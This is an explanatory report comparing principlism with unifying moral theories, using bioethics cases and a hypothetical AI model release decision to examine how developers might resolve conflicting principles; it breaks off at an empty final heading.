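# Principle lists and unifying theories as guides to AI developers' decisions

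## What are principle lists, unifying theories and AI safety frameworks?

A principle list is a short set of general moral principles, such as "do no harm" and "be fair", that people use to decide particular cases. The best-known list comes from medicine and has four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Principlism is the method of deciding moral cases by a few such principles, none of which always outranks the others. The method appeals to people because they can often agree on the list even when they disagree about the foundations of morality. It is harder to apply when the principles conflict, for instance when a treatment would help a patient who refuses it.

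Many philosophers think the way to settle such conflicts is a unifying theory, a moral theory that derives all duties from one basic principle or procedure. The two camps argue mostly about medicine, but companies that build the most capable AI models now face similar conflicts. Since 2023, several of these companies have published documents on how they will handle severe risks.

### Ross's plural duties

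Modern principle lists draw heavily on the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) argues against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. In Ross's main counterexample, keeping a promise to one person would give her 1,000 units of good, breaking it would give 1,001 units to someone who was promised nothing, and all other effects are equal. Moore's view implies that one should break the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone believes this on reflection, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. But he did not think promises were absolute. He thought that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so would prevent a serious accident.

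To reconcile both views, he used the idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in the case at hand. He apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out false, whereas he meant something real in the situation. An outweighed duty still matters, so the person who misses the appointment should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the friend.

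Ross's list has seven duties. Fidelity (keeping promises and not lying) and reparation (making good the wrongs one has done) arise from one's own past acts, and gratitude arises from what others have done for one. Justice, for Ross, means distributing happiness according to people's merit. The other three are beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). The exact number matters little, because Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final, and a few pages later he concluded that beneficence and self-improvement rest on the same ground.

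Ross held that the duty not to harm is more binding than the duty to help, and that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude are especially strong. He found no other general rules for comparing duties. He thought a person has to study the situation until she forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing, and that she takes a moral risk whichever way she decides.

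This position is a form of pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral principles which no further principle explains or ranks. Unifying theories take the opposite view, monism, which holds that all moral obligations stem from one ultimate principle (Pianalto, 2023, *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties*).

### The Belmont Report

Principle lists entered public policy because of research scandals. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Black men in Alabama. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study initially involved 600 men, 399 of whom had syphilis. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, and told the men that the treatment was for "bad blood". By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it.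 The study continued until 1972, when the Associated Press published a story about it.

Henry Beecher, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, reviewed recent medical papers and in 1966 published a selection that he thought raised serious ethical concerns (White, 2020, *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*). In July 1974 Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose tasks included identifying the basic ethical principles for research on people.

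*The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles* (Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi, 2022) traces the Commission's list to a meeting in February 1976 at the Belmont conference center. Karen Lebacqz, a theologian on the Commission, proposed seven principles, including separate ones for benefits to research subjects, benefits to others, harms to subjects and harms to others. The staff philosopher, Stephen Toulmin, wanted an eighth, on protecting the weak. Another commissioner, Joseph Brady, reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice, and in later discussion "freedom" became "respect for persons".

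The commissioners had agreed on three principles but not on what they required when the job of writing the report fell to a new staff member, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 interview by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he recalled asking the staff director what the principles meant. The director was not sure, doubted that the Commission was sure, and told Beauchamp it was his job to find out.

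The result appeared in 1979 as the Belmont Report, and its full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*. It pairs each principle with a practice:

| Principle | What it requires | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to choose for themselves, and protect those who are less able to | Informed consent |
| Beneficence | Do not harm; maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms | Assessment of risks and benefits |
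| Justice | Share the benefits and burdens of research fairly | Selection of subjects |

The pairing makes the principles usable. Members of a review board can check whether a consent form explains the risks even if they have no settled view of what respect for persons is. The pairing helps less when principles conflict, and the commissioners acknowledged that their principles could not always resolve a problem beyond dispute. Their example was research that exposes children to more than minimal risk with no prospect of direct benefit to them. Some people thought such research inadmissible, while others pointed out that a ban would rule out work of great benefit to children in the future. The report presents this as a hard choice and does not resolve it.

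The three principles have no official ranking, but Beauchamp told HHS that they had acquired one in practice. Consent had to be met first, because research could not go ahead without it. Beneficence came next, and justice trailed in third place.

### The four principles

While he was drafting the report, Beauchamp was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress, a Georgetown University colleague trained in religious ethics. The book, first published in 1979, set out the four principles that most doctors now learn. Its main change from Belmont was to make nonmaleficence a separate principle, where the Commission had put "do not harm" under beneficence. It also used respect for autonomy in place of the broader respect for persons, which Beauchamp thought had mixed up several considerations.

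Beauchamp's 1994 article *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* defines the four principles. Respect for autonomy means respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous people. Nonmaleficence means avoiding causing harm to others. Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. All four are prima facie in Ross's sense. Beauchamp and Childress use specification and balancing to get from these principles to a decision. Specification means narrowing a principle until it is specific enough to guide action in a kind of case. Balancing means judging which of two conflicting principles weighs more in a particular case.

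The book grew out of lectures that Beauchamp and Childress gave in the mid-1970s to doctors, nurses, scientists and officials. If pressed, Beauchamp favoured consequentialism, the family of theories in which an act's results make it right or wrong. Childress, influenced by Ross, favoured an ethics of duties. They say they expected to have to choose between the two approaches but found that both supported the same principles. Their agreement is still the best argument for a principle list, although it comes from only two people, who were friendly colleagues at one university.

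Shea (2020), a critic of the four-principles framework, says in *Forty Years of the Four Principles* that it is probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics. It has many competitors, and a survey he summarises sorts them by how many principles they contain, from one to ten.

### Unifying theories, standards and checklists

Three unifying theories matter most for what follows. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Kantian ethics, after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to act on, and never to treat a person merely as a means. According to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one somebody could reasonably reject.

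A unifying theory is attractive because it would give conflicting duties a common source that people could use to decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* credits a classic version of this argument to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Common-sense morality requires people to keep their promises and to rescue strangers in mortal danger, but it has no way to decide between these duties when people cannot do both. Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism did. The main practical obstacle, according to the same entry, is that philosophers have not agreed on which unifying theory to adopt.

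A moral theory may offer a standard, which is an account of what makes acts right, or a procedure for reaching decisions, or both. A person can accept a theory's standard without using it as a procedure. A utilitarian doctor may believe that total well-being is what makes a decision right and still strictly follow the hospital's consent rules, because she expects that she would miscalculate total well-being at the bedside. She has a utilitarian standard and a non-utilitarian procedure. Ross made a related point against the theory that pleasure is the only good. He argued that the effects of any act are so various that the theory only appears to provide a readily usable test. It is also possible to have a procedure without a standard. A committee that settles everything by majority vote has a procedure, but the vote does not explain what would make its decisions right. Someone who demands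 a unifying theory for doctors or AI companies might want a standard or a procedure, and an argument for a unifying standard is not yet an argument for a unifying procedure.

"Checklist" also has two meanings. A procedural checklist is a list of things to do or confirm. Before an operation, for example, a surgical team may use one to check the patient's identity, the site of the incision and known allergies. Ticking one item never prevents the team from ticking another. Critics who call the four principles a checklist mean a list of things to consider with no account of how they combine into a decision. Its items can conflict, and a person can consider them all carefully and be no closer to knowing what to do. Beauchamp himself described the Belmont Report to HHS as "almost like a capsule summary of the considerations" that researchers must take into account, which is fairly close to the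 critics' description.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models says how it will assess and limit severe risks from them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the company is to apply stronger safeguards. They guide the company's managers, safety staff and board. Developers also write documents that set out how a model should behave, for instance when a user asks for dangerous help. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are of this type. The two types are easy to confuse because both contain ethical language, but even if a model behaved exactly as its developer intended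 in every test, the company would still have to decide whether to release it.

### The release case

This report uses one example of that decision throughout. A developer has trained a model that speeds up medical research but could also help someone cause mass harm. The developer can release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted users (say, hospitals and universities whose identity and purpose the developer has checked), or not release it.

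The main argument for general release is that it could save patients' lives. If the model brings a treatment forward by a year, some people will live who would otherwise have died, and this becomes more likely as more researchers get access. General release also respects the choices of users, nearly all of whom mean no harm, and a small laboratory in a poor country does not have to prove its credentials to a foreign company. The main argument against it is that a handful of malicious users might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and their victims would never have agreed to the risk.

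Restricting the model to vetted users keeps much of the medical benefit and sharply cuts the number of people who could misuse it. But whoever vets the users will find large institutions in rich countries easiest to approve, so the restriction would tend to burden researchers who already have the fewest resources. Vetting can also fail, because thieves can steal credentials and an approved user may have bad intentions.

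Withholding the model eliminates the danger from its users, but someone could still steal it. Patients who would have benefited from the model will never find out, so their loss is easy to overlook. Withholding may also achieve little if a competitor is about to release something similar, because the marginal risk (the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose) could then be small. The developer also stands to make money from a release, which is not a moral reason in the relevant sense but could easily affect how the company weighs the moral reasons.

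Better evidence would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because even a developer that knew the odds exactly would have to decide how much medical progress justifies how large a chance of disaster. A company could use the same list of four principles to defend either releasing the model, by citing beneficence, or withholding it, by citing nonmaleficence. What entitles a developer to choose one principle over another when they conflict?

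## How does principlism get from four principles to a decision?

In Beauchamp and Childress's account, the person deciding identifies the principles at stake, makes them more specific, balances whatever still conflicts, and then tests the result against her other moral beliefs. In practice, people move back and forth between these steps. Beauchamp and Childress do not think any one of the four principles settles a conflict by itself. Bioethicists often try the method on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion.

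### Where the principles come from

Beauchamp and Childress take their list from what they call the common morality, the norms that all people committed to morality share. These include norms against killing and breaking promises. Particular moralities, such as the code of a religion or a profession, bind only some people. Beauchamp argued in 1994 that people agree about these general norms far more than philosophers agree about moral theories, which makes the norms a safer place to start.

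He also admitted the choice of these four principles was partly historical. Doctors had long recognised duties to help patients and not to harm them, but had paid much less attention to autonomy and justice. Thomas Percival, a British physician who published a book on medical ethics in 1803, thought patients lost their right to the truth when hearing it might kill them. Percival was plainly committed to morality, so his view is a problem for the claim that respect for autonomy, as doctors now understand it, belongs to a morality everyone shares.

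According to Shea's summary, the bioethicist Griffin Trotter accepts that a common morality exists but thinks it contains only a few thin norms. He argues that many of the norms in Beauchamp and Childress's book reflect modern liberal values popular among Western intellectuals. Beauchamp had rejected a similar charge in a 2016 lecture at Aarhus University, denying that the principles were parochial or that respect for autonomy took priority over the others. In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) argued that critics who deny there is any common morality misunderstand the framework, and that the proposed alternatives have serious problems.

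Each side may be right about different norms. Almost everyone accepts that one should not harm people without good reason, and they can agree partly because the principle leaves so much open. They may not accept a detailed rule about consent that someone later builds on it.

### Specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson defined specification in a 1990 article. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out the three requirements in his definition:

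- Every act that complies with the specified norm must also comply with the original norm. Richardson calls this extensional narrowing. To apply the test, one reads both norms as if they had no exceptions.
- The specified norm must add substance, for example by indicating who is to act, towards whom, when, where, how or why. Merely carving out an exception is not enough.
- The additions must be relevant to the original norm, so that nobody can attach an unrelated rider to it.

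A rule can easily fail the narrowing test. Beauchamp and Childress once specified respect for autonomy as a rule to follow a patient's advance directive (written instructions for a time when the patient can no longer decide) whenever it is clear and relevant. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, describe a patient who changes her mind before she loses the capacity to decide but never updates the document. A doctor who followed it would comply with the rule without respecting her autonomy. They suggest that the rule should require doctors to respect autonomy by following the directive, which keeps the original principle inside the new norm.

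Specification differs from deduction because it requires someone to add detail that the principle leaves out, and to defend that detail. From "never lie" and "this statement would be a lie", one can deduce that one must not make the statement. But "respect autonomy" leaves open whether a document signed years ago still expresses what the patient wants, so one cannot deduce a rule about advance directives from it. Beauchamp accordingly holds that principles support particular judgements but do not entail them.

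His example concerns doctors who also do research. Such a doctor has a duty to give her present patients the best care and a duty to produce knowledge that will help future patients. One possible rule would forbid doctors to use their own patients in their research. If that rule would sometimes leave everyone worse off, a different one could let a doctor hold both roles as long as she tells her patients about the conflict of interest. Neither of her original duties included this duty to disclose.

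When specification succeeds, the duties stop conflicting and nobody has to judge which is weightier. Richardson thought it would often succeed, though not always.

### Balancing

Beauchamp and Childress use specification mainly to develop policies and balancing mainly to decide particular cases. In an example that *Compassionate Principlism* takes from their textbook, a doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, the patient's life outweighs the trip. She can give reasons for her choice without putting numbers on the two duties.

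To make balancing less arbitrary, Beauchamp and Childress set six conditions for infringing one norm to follow another. In *Challenging Operations*, Clarinval and Biller-Andorno (2014) recommend the same conditions to humanitarian aid workers, who may have to decide which of several needy populations gets scarce supplies. The table applies the six conditions to a psychologist who is considering whether to break confidentiality and warn someone her patient has credibly threatened to kill.

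| Condition | What it rules out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| There are good reasons to act on the overriding norm rather than the infringed one | Overriding a norm on a hunch or for convenience | She warns the victim because she finds the patient unpleasant |
| The aim has a realistic prospect of success | Infringing a norm for nothing | She discloses the threat to someone who cannot reach the victim |
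| No morally preferable alternative is available | Infringing a norm when a better course would do | She breaks confidentiality although the patient would agree to enter hospital |
| The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim | Going further than necessary | She hands over all her therapy notes |
| The agent has minimised the infringement's bad effects | Ignoring the damage that remains | She leaves the patient to learn of the disclosure from the police |
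| The agent has treated everyone affected impartially | Favouritism and prejudice | She would warn a friend but not a stranger |

Most of these conditions restrain someone who already thinks an infringement may be justified. Only the requirement of good reasons bears on whether the victim's safety matters more than the patient's privacy, and people can disagree about which reasons are good enough. DeMarco and Ford point out that the California court was split when it decided a case of this kind, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in 1976. Some justices thought the balance favoured disclosure, while others did not.

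The conditions also overlap. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* examines a related list that Childress and colleagues drew up for public health, and argues that two of its conditions are logically equivalent. If officials can get tuberculosis patients to complete treatment by offering incentives, then detaining them is neither necessary nor the least infringement. Similarly, a psychologist who discloses more than she needs to has missed a morally preferable alternative. Meeting all six conditions therefore means less than passing six independent tests would.

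### Reflective equilibrium

The last step is reflective equilibrium, a method that Beauchamp and Childress take from the political philosopher John Rawls. One starts with considered judgements, the moral convictions in which one has the most confidence and suspects the least bias. Beauchamp's examples include the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance. One then revises the principles, the judgements or both until they fit together. Beauchamp considers a specified norm acceptable if it increases the support that the other norms in the set give one another.

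Furlan objects that this starting point does not favour four principles over one. For Beauchamp, a considered judgement is a moral judgement that a competent person makes impartially and that applies to all relevantly similar cases. Furlan thinks a utilitarian's claim about happiness meets this description. He is right that reflective equilibrium does not exclude a unifying theory at the outset. But a utilitarian who uses the method must still reconcile her theory with convictions such as Ross's about promises, or explain why she is giving them up.

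### An adult refuses a transfusion

Suppose a competent adult is losing a lot of blood from an ulcer, and a transfusion is his best chance of survival. He is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses it because he believes that accepting blood would deprive him of eternal salvation. In *Applying the four principles*, Macklin (2003) examines an analysis of this case by Raanan Gillon, a British defender of principlism.

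At first the principles seem to conflict. Respect for autonomy favours honouring the refusal, while beneficence favours the transfusion. Nonmaleficence also favours the transfusion if deliberately withholding an effective treatment counts as harming the patient. Justice could matter too, because treating him without blood may use resources that other patients need. Gillon thinks the extra expense is too small to override the patient's wishes, and that the patient's rights also support honouring them.

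The doctor might specify respect for autonomy as "respect the autonomy of competent adults by honouring their informed and voluntary refusals of treatment on religious grounds, even when they will probably die." Anyone who follows this norm also respects autonomy, and the additions are relevant, so it meets Richardson's requirements. The doctor must then check that the refusal is informed and voluntary. Macklin mentions anecdotal evidence that some Witnesses refuse blood in front of relatives or a church elder but accept it when a doctor speaks to them alone. The doctor should therefore try to speak to the patient in private and make sure he understands what will happen if he refuses.

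Beneficence also needs specifying. Gillon reasons that if a benefit is whatever the patient himself values most, the transfusion does not benefit this patient, who thinks losing salvation is worse than dying. On this reading, the conflict disappears. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, also defends the refusal, arguing that a patient who has autonomously accepted the authority of his religious institution has a reasonable basis for refusing.

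A doctor who thinks her first duty is to save lives will specify beneficence differently, and for her the conflict remains. She must then ask whether she may override the refusal. A forced transfusion has a realistic prospect of success, but it may fail the condition on alternatives if a bloodless treatment could work. Above all, she needs a good reason to put her view of the patient's interests ahead of his view of them.

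Macklin considers one possible reason. She imagines that the patient has four children, a wife with no job skills, and life insurance that would support them for only a year or two. If the doctor's duty of beneficence extends to the family, the harm of letting him die is much greater. But Macklin also imagines that forced transfusions would lead church elders to discourage other Witnesses from seeking medical care, and some of those people would die. Extending beneficence beyond the patient therefore gives reasons both for and against forcing the transfusion. She concludes that doctors owe more to their patients than to other people and should give priority to the patient's own assessment.

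The doctor can now test her norm by reflective equilibrium. Most people think that a competent adult may also refuse an amputation for secular reasons, and it is hard to see why only religious refusals should count. She should therefore drop the restriction to religious grounds. Her revised norm is that doctors should honour the informed and voluntary refusals of competent adults, whatever their reasons and even when the patient will probably die.

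### The patient is a child

Now suppose the patient is two years old and the parents refuse the transfusion on the same religious grounds. The child has no religious convictions or settled values for the doctor to respect, so the norm about competent adults does not apply. Parents normally decide for small children, but here they are risking the child's life rather than their own.

Beauchamp specifies respect for parental decisions to fit such cases. His norm, which DeMarco and Ford quote, is that it is wrong to disregard parents' refusal of treatment unless the refusal amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. Refusing blood that the child needs to survive is a form of neglect, so the refusal falls under the exception. Beauchamp concludes that doctors are morally required to overrule the parents. But the exception only makes overruling them permissible. To show that it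 is required, he also needs the duty to benefit the child or the child's own rights.

Macklin and Gillon agree that doctors should give the transfusion, but for different reasons. Gillon thinks parents lose their authority when society regards their decisions as clearly against the child's interests. Macklin replies that a society can be wrong, as the American South was about slavery, and that doctors should rely on medical evidence about whether the child will live or die. Another philosopher, Mark Sheldon, denies that the state can know whether death would harm a child when eternal life may be at stake. He still reluctantly supports intervention because he thinks the state should ensure that children grow up to decide such things for themselves.

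Here, people with different views about what harms a child agree about what to do, as principlists hope. The agreement is less secure when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness in her late teens. Macklin thinks such a patient should arguably be free to refuse blood if her decision is autonomous, but she calls even this problematic.

### Incompatible specifications

The two doctors in the adult case specify the same principle in incompatible ways. One takes benefiting a patient to mean prolonging his life, and the other takes it to mean promoting what he values. Richardson's requirements do not settle which doctor is right, because applying the narrowing test requires already knowing what counts as a benefit. Shea therefore argues that principlism needs a theory of the good, an account of what makes people's lives go better or worse.

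Appealing to rights causes a similar problem. Richardson once specified respect for parents as respect for their reasonable choices, so long as those choices respect the child's rights. DeMarco and Ford describe a case that the bioethicist Carson Strong used against him. A newborn has a severe chromosomal disorder, an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach, and a 10% chance of surviving her first year. Her parents refuse surgery. Two people could accept Richardson's norm and still disagree about whether the child has a right to the operation.

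Beauchamp and Childress concede that a specification can be arbitrary or biased, and they rely on reflective equilibrium to expose the bad ones. This method catches a norm that clashes with a person's other convictions, but each doctor's beliefs may be consistent. Beauchamp does not claim that the method always produces a single answer. He thinks bioethics has no authoritative text and that communities build up their norms over time. He also allows people to resolve a conflict through a procedure or an authority when the principles support doing so. A hospital can therefore adopt one of the two specifications as its policy, which gives staff a rule to follow but does not show that the doctor who disagrees is mistaken.

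Furlan also argues that a specified norm cannot both stay faithful to the original and change its content, as Richardson requires. This objection is weaker, because someone who agrees to "meet for lunch at noon at the station" has added to a plan to "meet for lunch" without departing from it. The harder problem is what happens to the original norm afterwards. DeMarco and Ford note that on Richardson's account it can either remain alongside the new norm or be replaced by it. If it remains, the old conflict can return, and if it is replaced, someone has to justify losing whatever the new norm leaves out.

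### Can anyone write the rules down?

Furlan's main objection is more general and rests on the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of rules can fully capture how moral properties depend on non-moral facts. For example, telling the truth may be kind to one patient and cruel to another, and no list of non-moral features picks out all and only the kind acts. Furlan thinks that nobody could specify moral principles completely, because the combinations of facts are potentially infinite and almost any detail can change the moral significance of the others. He also thinks that trying would be unhelpful, because each conflict between specified rules would require another rule. He compares the result to the US tax code, which he says runs to 70,000 pages.

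The appeal to infinity proves Furlan's thesis only if moral cases also follow no pattern that people could write down. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but one short rule separates the odd from the even. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern, since people who learn a moral word from examples can apply it to new cases. Furlan replies that people can recognise a pattern without being able to reduce it to exact rules. This is plausible for kindness, and if it holds for morality generally, people cannot write a complete moral code.

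Principlists can accept that their framework is incomplete. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes Beauchamp and Childress as saying that no general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified system for health care ethics, and they tolerate some disunity and conflict in their own framework. Furlan doubts that people who start specifying principles have a natural stopping point. But a hospital can stop when its rules cover the cases its staff usually meet, and revise them when a new kind of case turns up. Furlan's argument is therefore much weaker against a two-page policy on patients who refuse blood than against a complete moral code, where it is strong.

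### Does balancing hide the reasons?

If no set of rules can cover every case, people have to use judgement, and it matters whether others can see how they used it. Richardson thinks that balancing principles tends to hide people's real reasons and gives them an excuse for laziness, since someone can declare that one principle weighs more without explaining why.

DeMarco and Ford think that Richardson has described only intuitive balancing, in which people give no reasons. In deliberative balancing, they explain why one value matters more in the case at hand. For instance, when parents refuse treatment for a child, a doctor can cite the near certainty of death without it and the small burden it imposes, and acknowledge that a smaller benefit might have changed her mind. DeMarco and Ford think that specification is more likely to hide such reasons. Once a hospital has a rule about neglect,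 its staff may argue over whether the word applies and forget the risks and burdens that prompted the rule. They add that Richardson himself relies on balancing in an example about whether to use disposable nappies despite the harm to the environment.

Both complaints apply mainly to careless work. A committee can balance two principles in one unexplained sentence, and it can also adopt a rule without recording why. DeMarco and Ford accept that careful balancing may produce a rule of thumb much like a specified norm, so the two methods are closer in practice than the dispute makes them seem. But they undervalue one advantage of fixed rules, which is that people can know them in advance. A Jehovah's Witness about to have an operation needs to know whether the surgeon will honour her refusal of blood, and a promise to weigh everything carefully at the time is little use to her.

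Neither method removes the need for judgement, as defenders of the four principles acknowledge. Beauchamp compares moral decisions to legal ones, in which judges also have to resolve conflicts between principles. In *Medical ethics* (1994), Gillon grants that the framework provides no method for choosing between principles, but he thinks people who are dissatisfied with this expect ethics to work like a computer program. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, two of the framework's best-known critics, think the principles are little more than a checklist without such a method.

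## Are the principles only a checklist?

In their 1990 article *A Critique of Principlism*, Clouser and Gert mocked people who met every medical dilemma by reciting the names of the principles like a mantra. They coined the word "principlism" as a term of criticism, though Beauchamp and Childress later adopted it. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, follows the dispute up to 2019, when Beauchamp and Childress published the final edition of their textbook. By then Clouser and Gert had expanded their criticism in a rival textbook written with Charles Culver.

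### The argument in steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The four principles are names for groups of considerations, like chapter headings. They remind people what to think about but do not tell them what to do.
2. Each principle takes up the main concern of a different moral theory. Respect for autonomy comes from Kant, beneficence from the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, justice from Rawls and nonmaleficence from Gert himself.
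3. The principles have no systematic relation to one another. Beauchamp and Childress neither rank them nor derive them from a common source.
4. People can rationally resolve a conflict between principles only if a theory relates them.
5. Therefore, people who have only the four principles cannot rationally resolve conflicts between them.

The fourth premise is easy to miss, but the conclusion does not follow without it, and Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, reads Clouser and Gert as holding it. The argument depends mainly on the third and fourth premises. The first is not enough, because precise rules can conflict too. A clinic might tell its staff never to reveal what a patient says in confidence and always to warn anyone a patient threatens to kill. Those rules are much more than chapter headings, but nobody can follow both when a patient confides a threat to kill someone.

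The second premise concerns only where the principles came from. Ross drew up all seven of his duties himself, and they still conflict. Anyone who has a reason to rank principles with mixed origins can do so. Spicer, in *Introduction*, a preface to a journal issue on principlism, describes a proposal by the bioethicist Robert Veatch. Veatch would balance the principles about good consequences against each other, do the same for the remaining principles, and give the second result strict priority over the first. Whatever its other faults, his proposal relates the principles systematically without deriving them from one source.

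One defence of principlism does not explain how to settle conflicts between the principles. Polansky and Cimakasky (2015), in *Aristotle and Principlism in Bioethics*, pair the four principles with the four cardinal virtues of Plato and Aristotle: autonomy with wisdom, beneficence with courage, nonmaleficence with moderation, and justice with justice. The pairing would give the principles a common origin, although matching beneficence with courage is a stretch. But it would not help a doctor decide whether to tell a patient the truth or spare him distress. She would still need the form of judgement that Aristotle called practical wisdom.

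Beauchamp and Childress accept the third premise, because they think the weight of each principle varies from case to case. The dispute is therefore over the fourth premise, which is false in its strong form. The doctor in DeMarco and Ford's example gave reasons that other people could examine for overriding a child's parents, without needing a ranking of all moral principles.

A weaker version is harder to answer. When careful people reach opposite conclusions, like the two doctors in the transfusion case, they have no impartial standard for deciding who went wrong. In Annoni's example, a doctor is considering whether to withhold information from a patient. She assesses the reasons, weighs them and decides the matter herself, although her own conduct is at issue. She may sincerely think she is being impartial. Beauchamp and Childress require impartiality but do not explain what it consists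 of, and Gert's system is meant to supply that explanation.

### Gert's rules and ideals

Gert had begun developing his system by 1966, about ten years before principlism. He thought he was describing morality, not inventing it. *Bernard Gert's Theory of Moral Rules and American Professional Military Ethics* (Hallgarth, 2003) compares Gert's aim to describing a grammar. Competent speakers follow grammatical rules without being able to state them, and Gert thought moral agents did the same with moral rules.

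He thinks the purpose of morality is to reduce the harm people suffer. Five of his ten rules prohibit causing harm directly: killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The other five prohibit conduct that tends to lead to harm: deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, disobeying the law and neglecting one's duty. Anyone who breaks a rule without an adequate reason is liable to punishment.

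Gert distinguishes these rules from moral ideals, such as working for Oxfam, which encourage people to prevent or relieve harm but do not usually require it. He reasons that a person can always refrain from killing anyone, but nobody can help everyone, so nobody could impartially follow a general duty to help. He eventually accepted one exception. People must help when they are almost uniquely placed to do so, they would sacrifice almost nothing, and the harm they would prevent is very serious.

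This distinction underlies another of the three critics' complaints about the four principles. Respect for autonomy forbids doctors to deceive patients, which is a rule, but Beauchamp and Childress also use it to require doctors to help patients deliberate, which Gert would usually class as an ideal. Beneficence also mixes rules and ideals. The critics think only nonmaleficence works properly as a rule. They call justice the prime example of a principle that is in effect "simply a checklist", because it requires people to distribute things fairly without committing them to any account of fairness.

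Gert offers a two-step procedure for someone considering breaking a rule. The person first describes the case using only its morally relevant features, in terms every moral agent could understand. They then estimate what would happen if everyone knew this kind of violation was allowed, and what would happen if everyone knew it was not. The violation is strongly justified if all impartial, rational people would favour allowing it, and unjustified if none would. If they would disagree, it is controversial, and someone who goes ahead may still be liable to punishment.

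### A threat made in confidence

This table shows how the psychologist whose patient has credibly threatened to kill someone might answer questions from Gert's list of morally relevant features.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Which rules would she break? | The rule against breaking promises, if she promised confidentiality, and perhaps the rule against neglecting her duty |
| What harms would she cause and prevent? | The patient may lose his freedom or give up treatment, but the intended victim may survive |
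| What do the people affected want and believe? | The patient wants secrecy and believes he has it, while the victim knows nothing and would presumably want a warning |
| Does a special relationship give her a duty to break the rule? | Her relationship is with the patient, so this depends on whether her profession also gives her duties to people he threatens |
| Could she achieve the same end without breaking a rule? | Possibly, if the patient agrees to enter hospital |

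In the second step, she imagines that everyone knows therapists may warn people in such cases. Some intended victims escape, but some patients stop confiding in their therapists or never seek treatment. If everyone knows instead that therapists will always keep silent, patients speak more freely, but some people die whom a warning would have saved. Most people would probably prefer to allow warnings, at least when the threat is serious and nothing else is likely to work.

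She has already used judgement at several points. She had to decide how to describe the act. "Warning someone whom a patient has credibly threatened to kill" and "revealing something a therapist finds alarming" both fit what she plans to do, but people would be much more willing to allow the first. She also had to forecast the effects of a known practice of warning. Suppose it would save ten people a year but drive some dangerous patients out of treatment. The practice would save lives overall if those patients then killed four people whom they would otherwise have spared, but would lead to more deaths if they killed fourteen. She cannot get the number saved or the number killed from the moral rules. Even people who agreed on both numbers might disagree about how much loss of privacy is worth accepting to save a life.

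The rule "do your duty" doesn't tell the psychologist whether a therapist has a duty to protect strangers from her patients, which was the issue in *Tarasoff*. Until her profession or a court settles that, the rule only names a topic for her to consider, as "be just" does.

Gert's procedure therefore still requires judgement, but the judgement is now about whether a kind of act should be publicly allowed. One advantage is that someone deciding this finds it harder to make an exception for herself. The psychologist cannot justify a disclosure that she would accept only if nobody found out. The test also helps with Annoni's doctor, because patients would have less reason to believe a good diagnosis if everyone knew that doctors could hide a bad one whenever they thought it kind. Arras agrees that the test gives a clear answer in some cases, such as lying to potential research subjects to get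 their consent, because people would stop trusting researchers.

Gert, Clouser and Culver did not expect their own theory to settle every moral disagreement. They thought that equally informed, impartial and rational people could still disagree because they rank harms or estimate probabilities differently, and that any theory denying this was false. They therefore cannot reject principlism merely because it leaves some conflicts unresolved, though they can object that Beauchamp and Childress lack a good test of impartiality.

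Arras also doubts that Gert is only describing a morality everyone shares. Gert offers no anthropological evidence that everyone shares it, and Arras wonders why Kant and Mill failed to notice morality's true nature if agreement on it is overwhelming. The doubt is especially serious for the two-step procedure. Many people grew up with rules against killing and lying, but it is much less obvious that they decide when to break a promise by imagining a public system of permissions.

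### The replies from Beauchamp, Childress and Lustig

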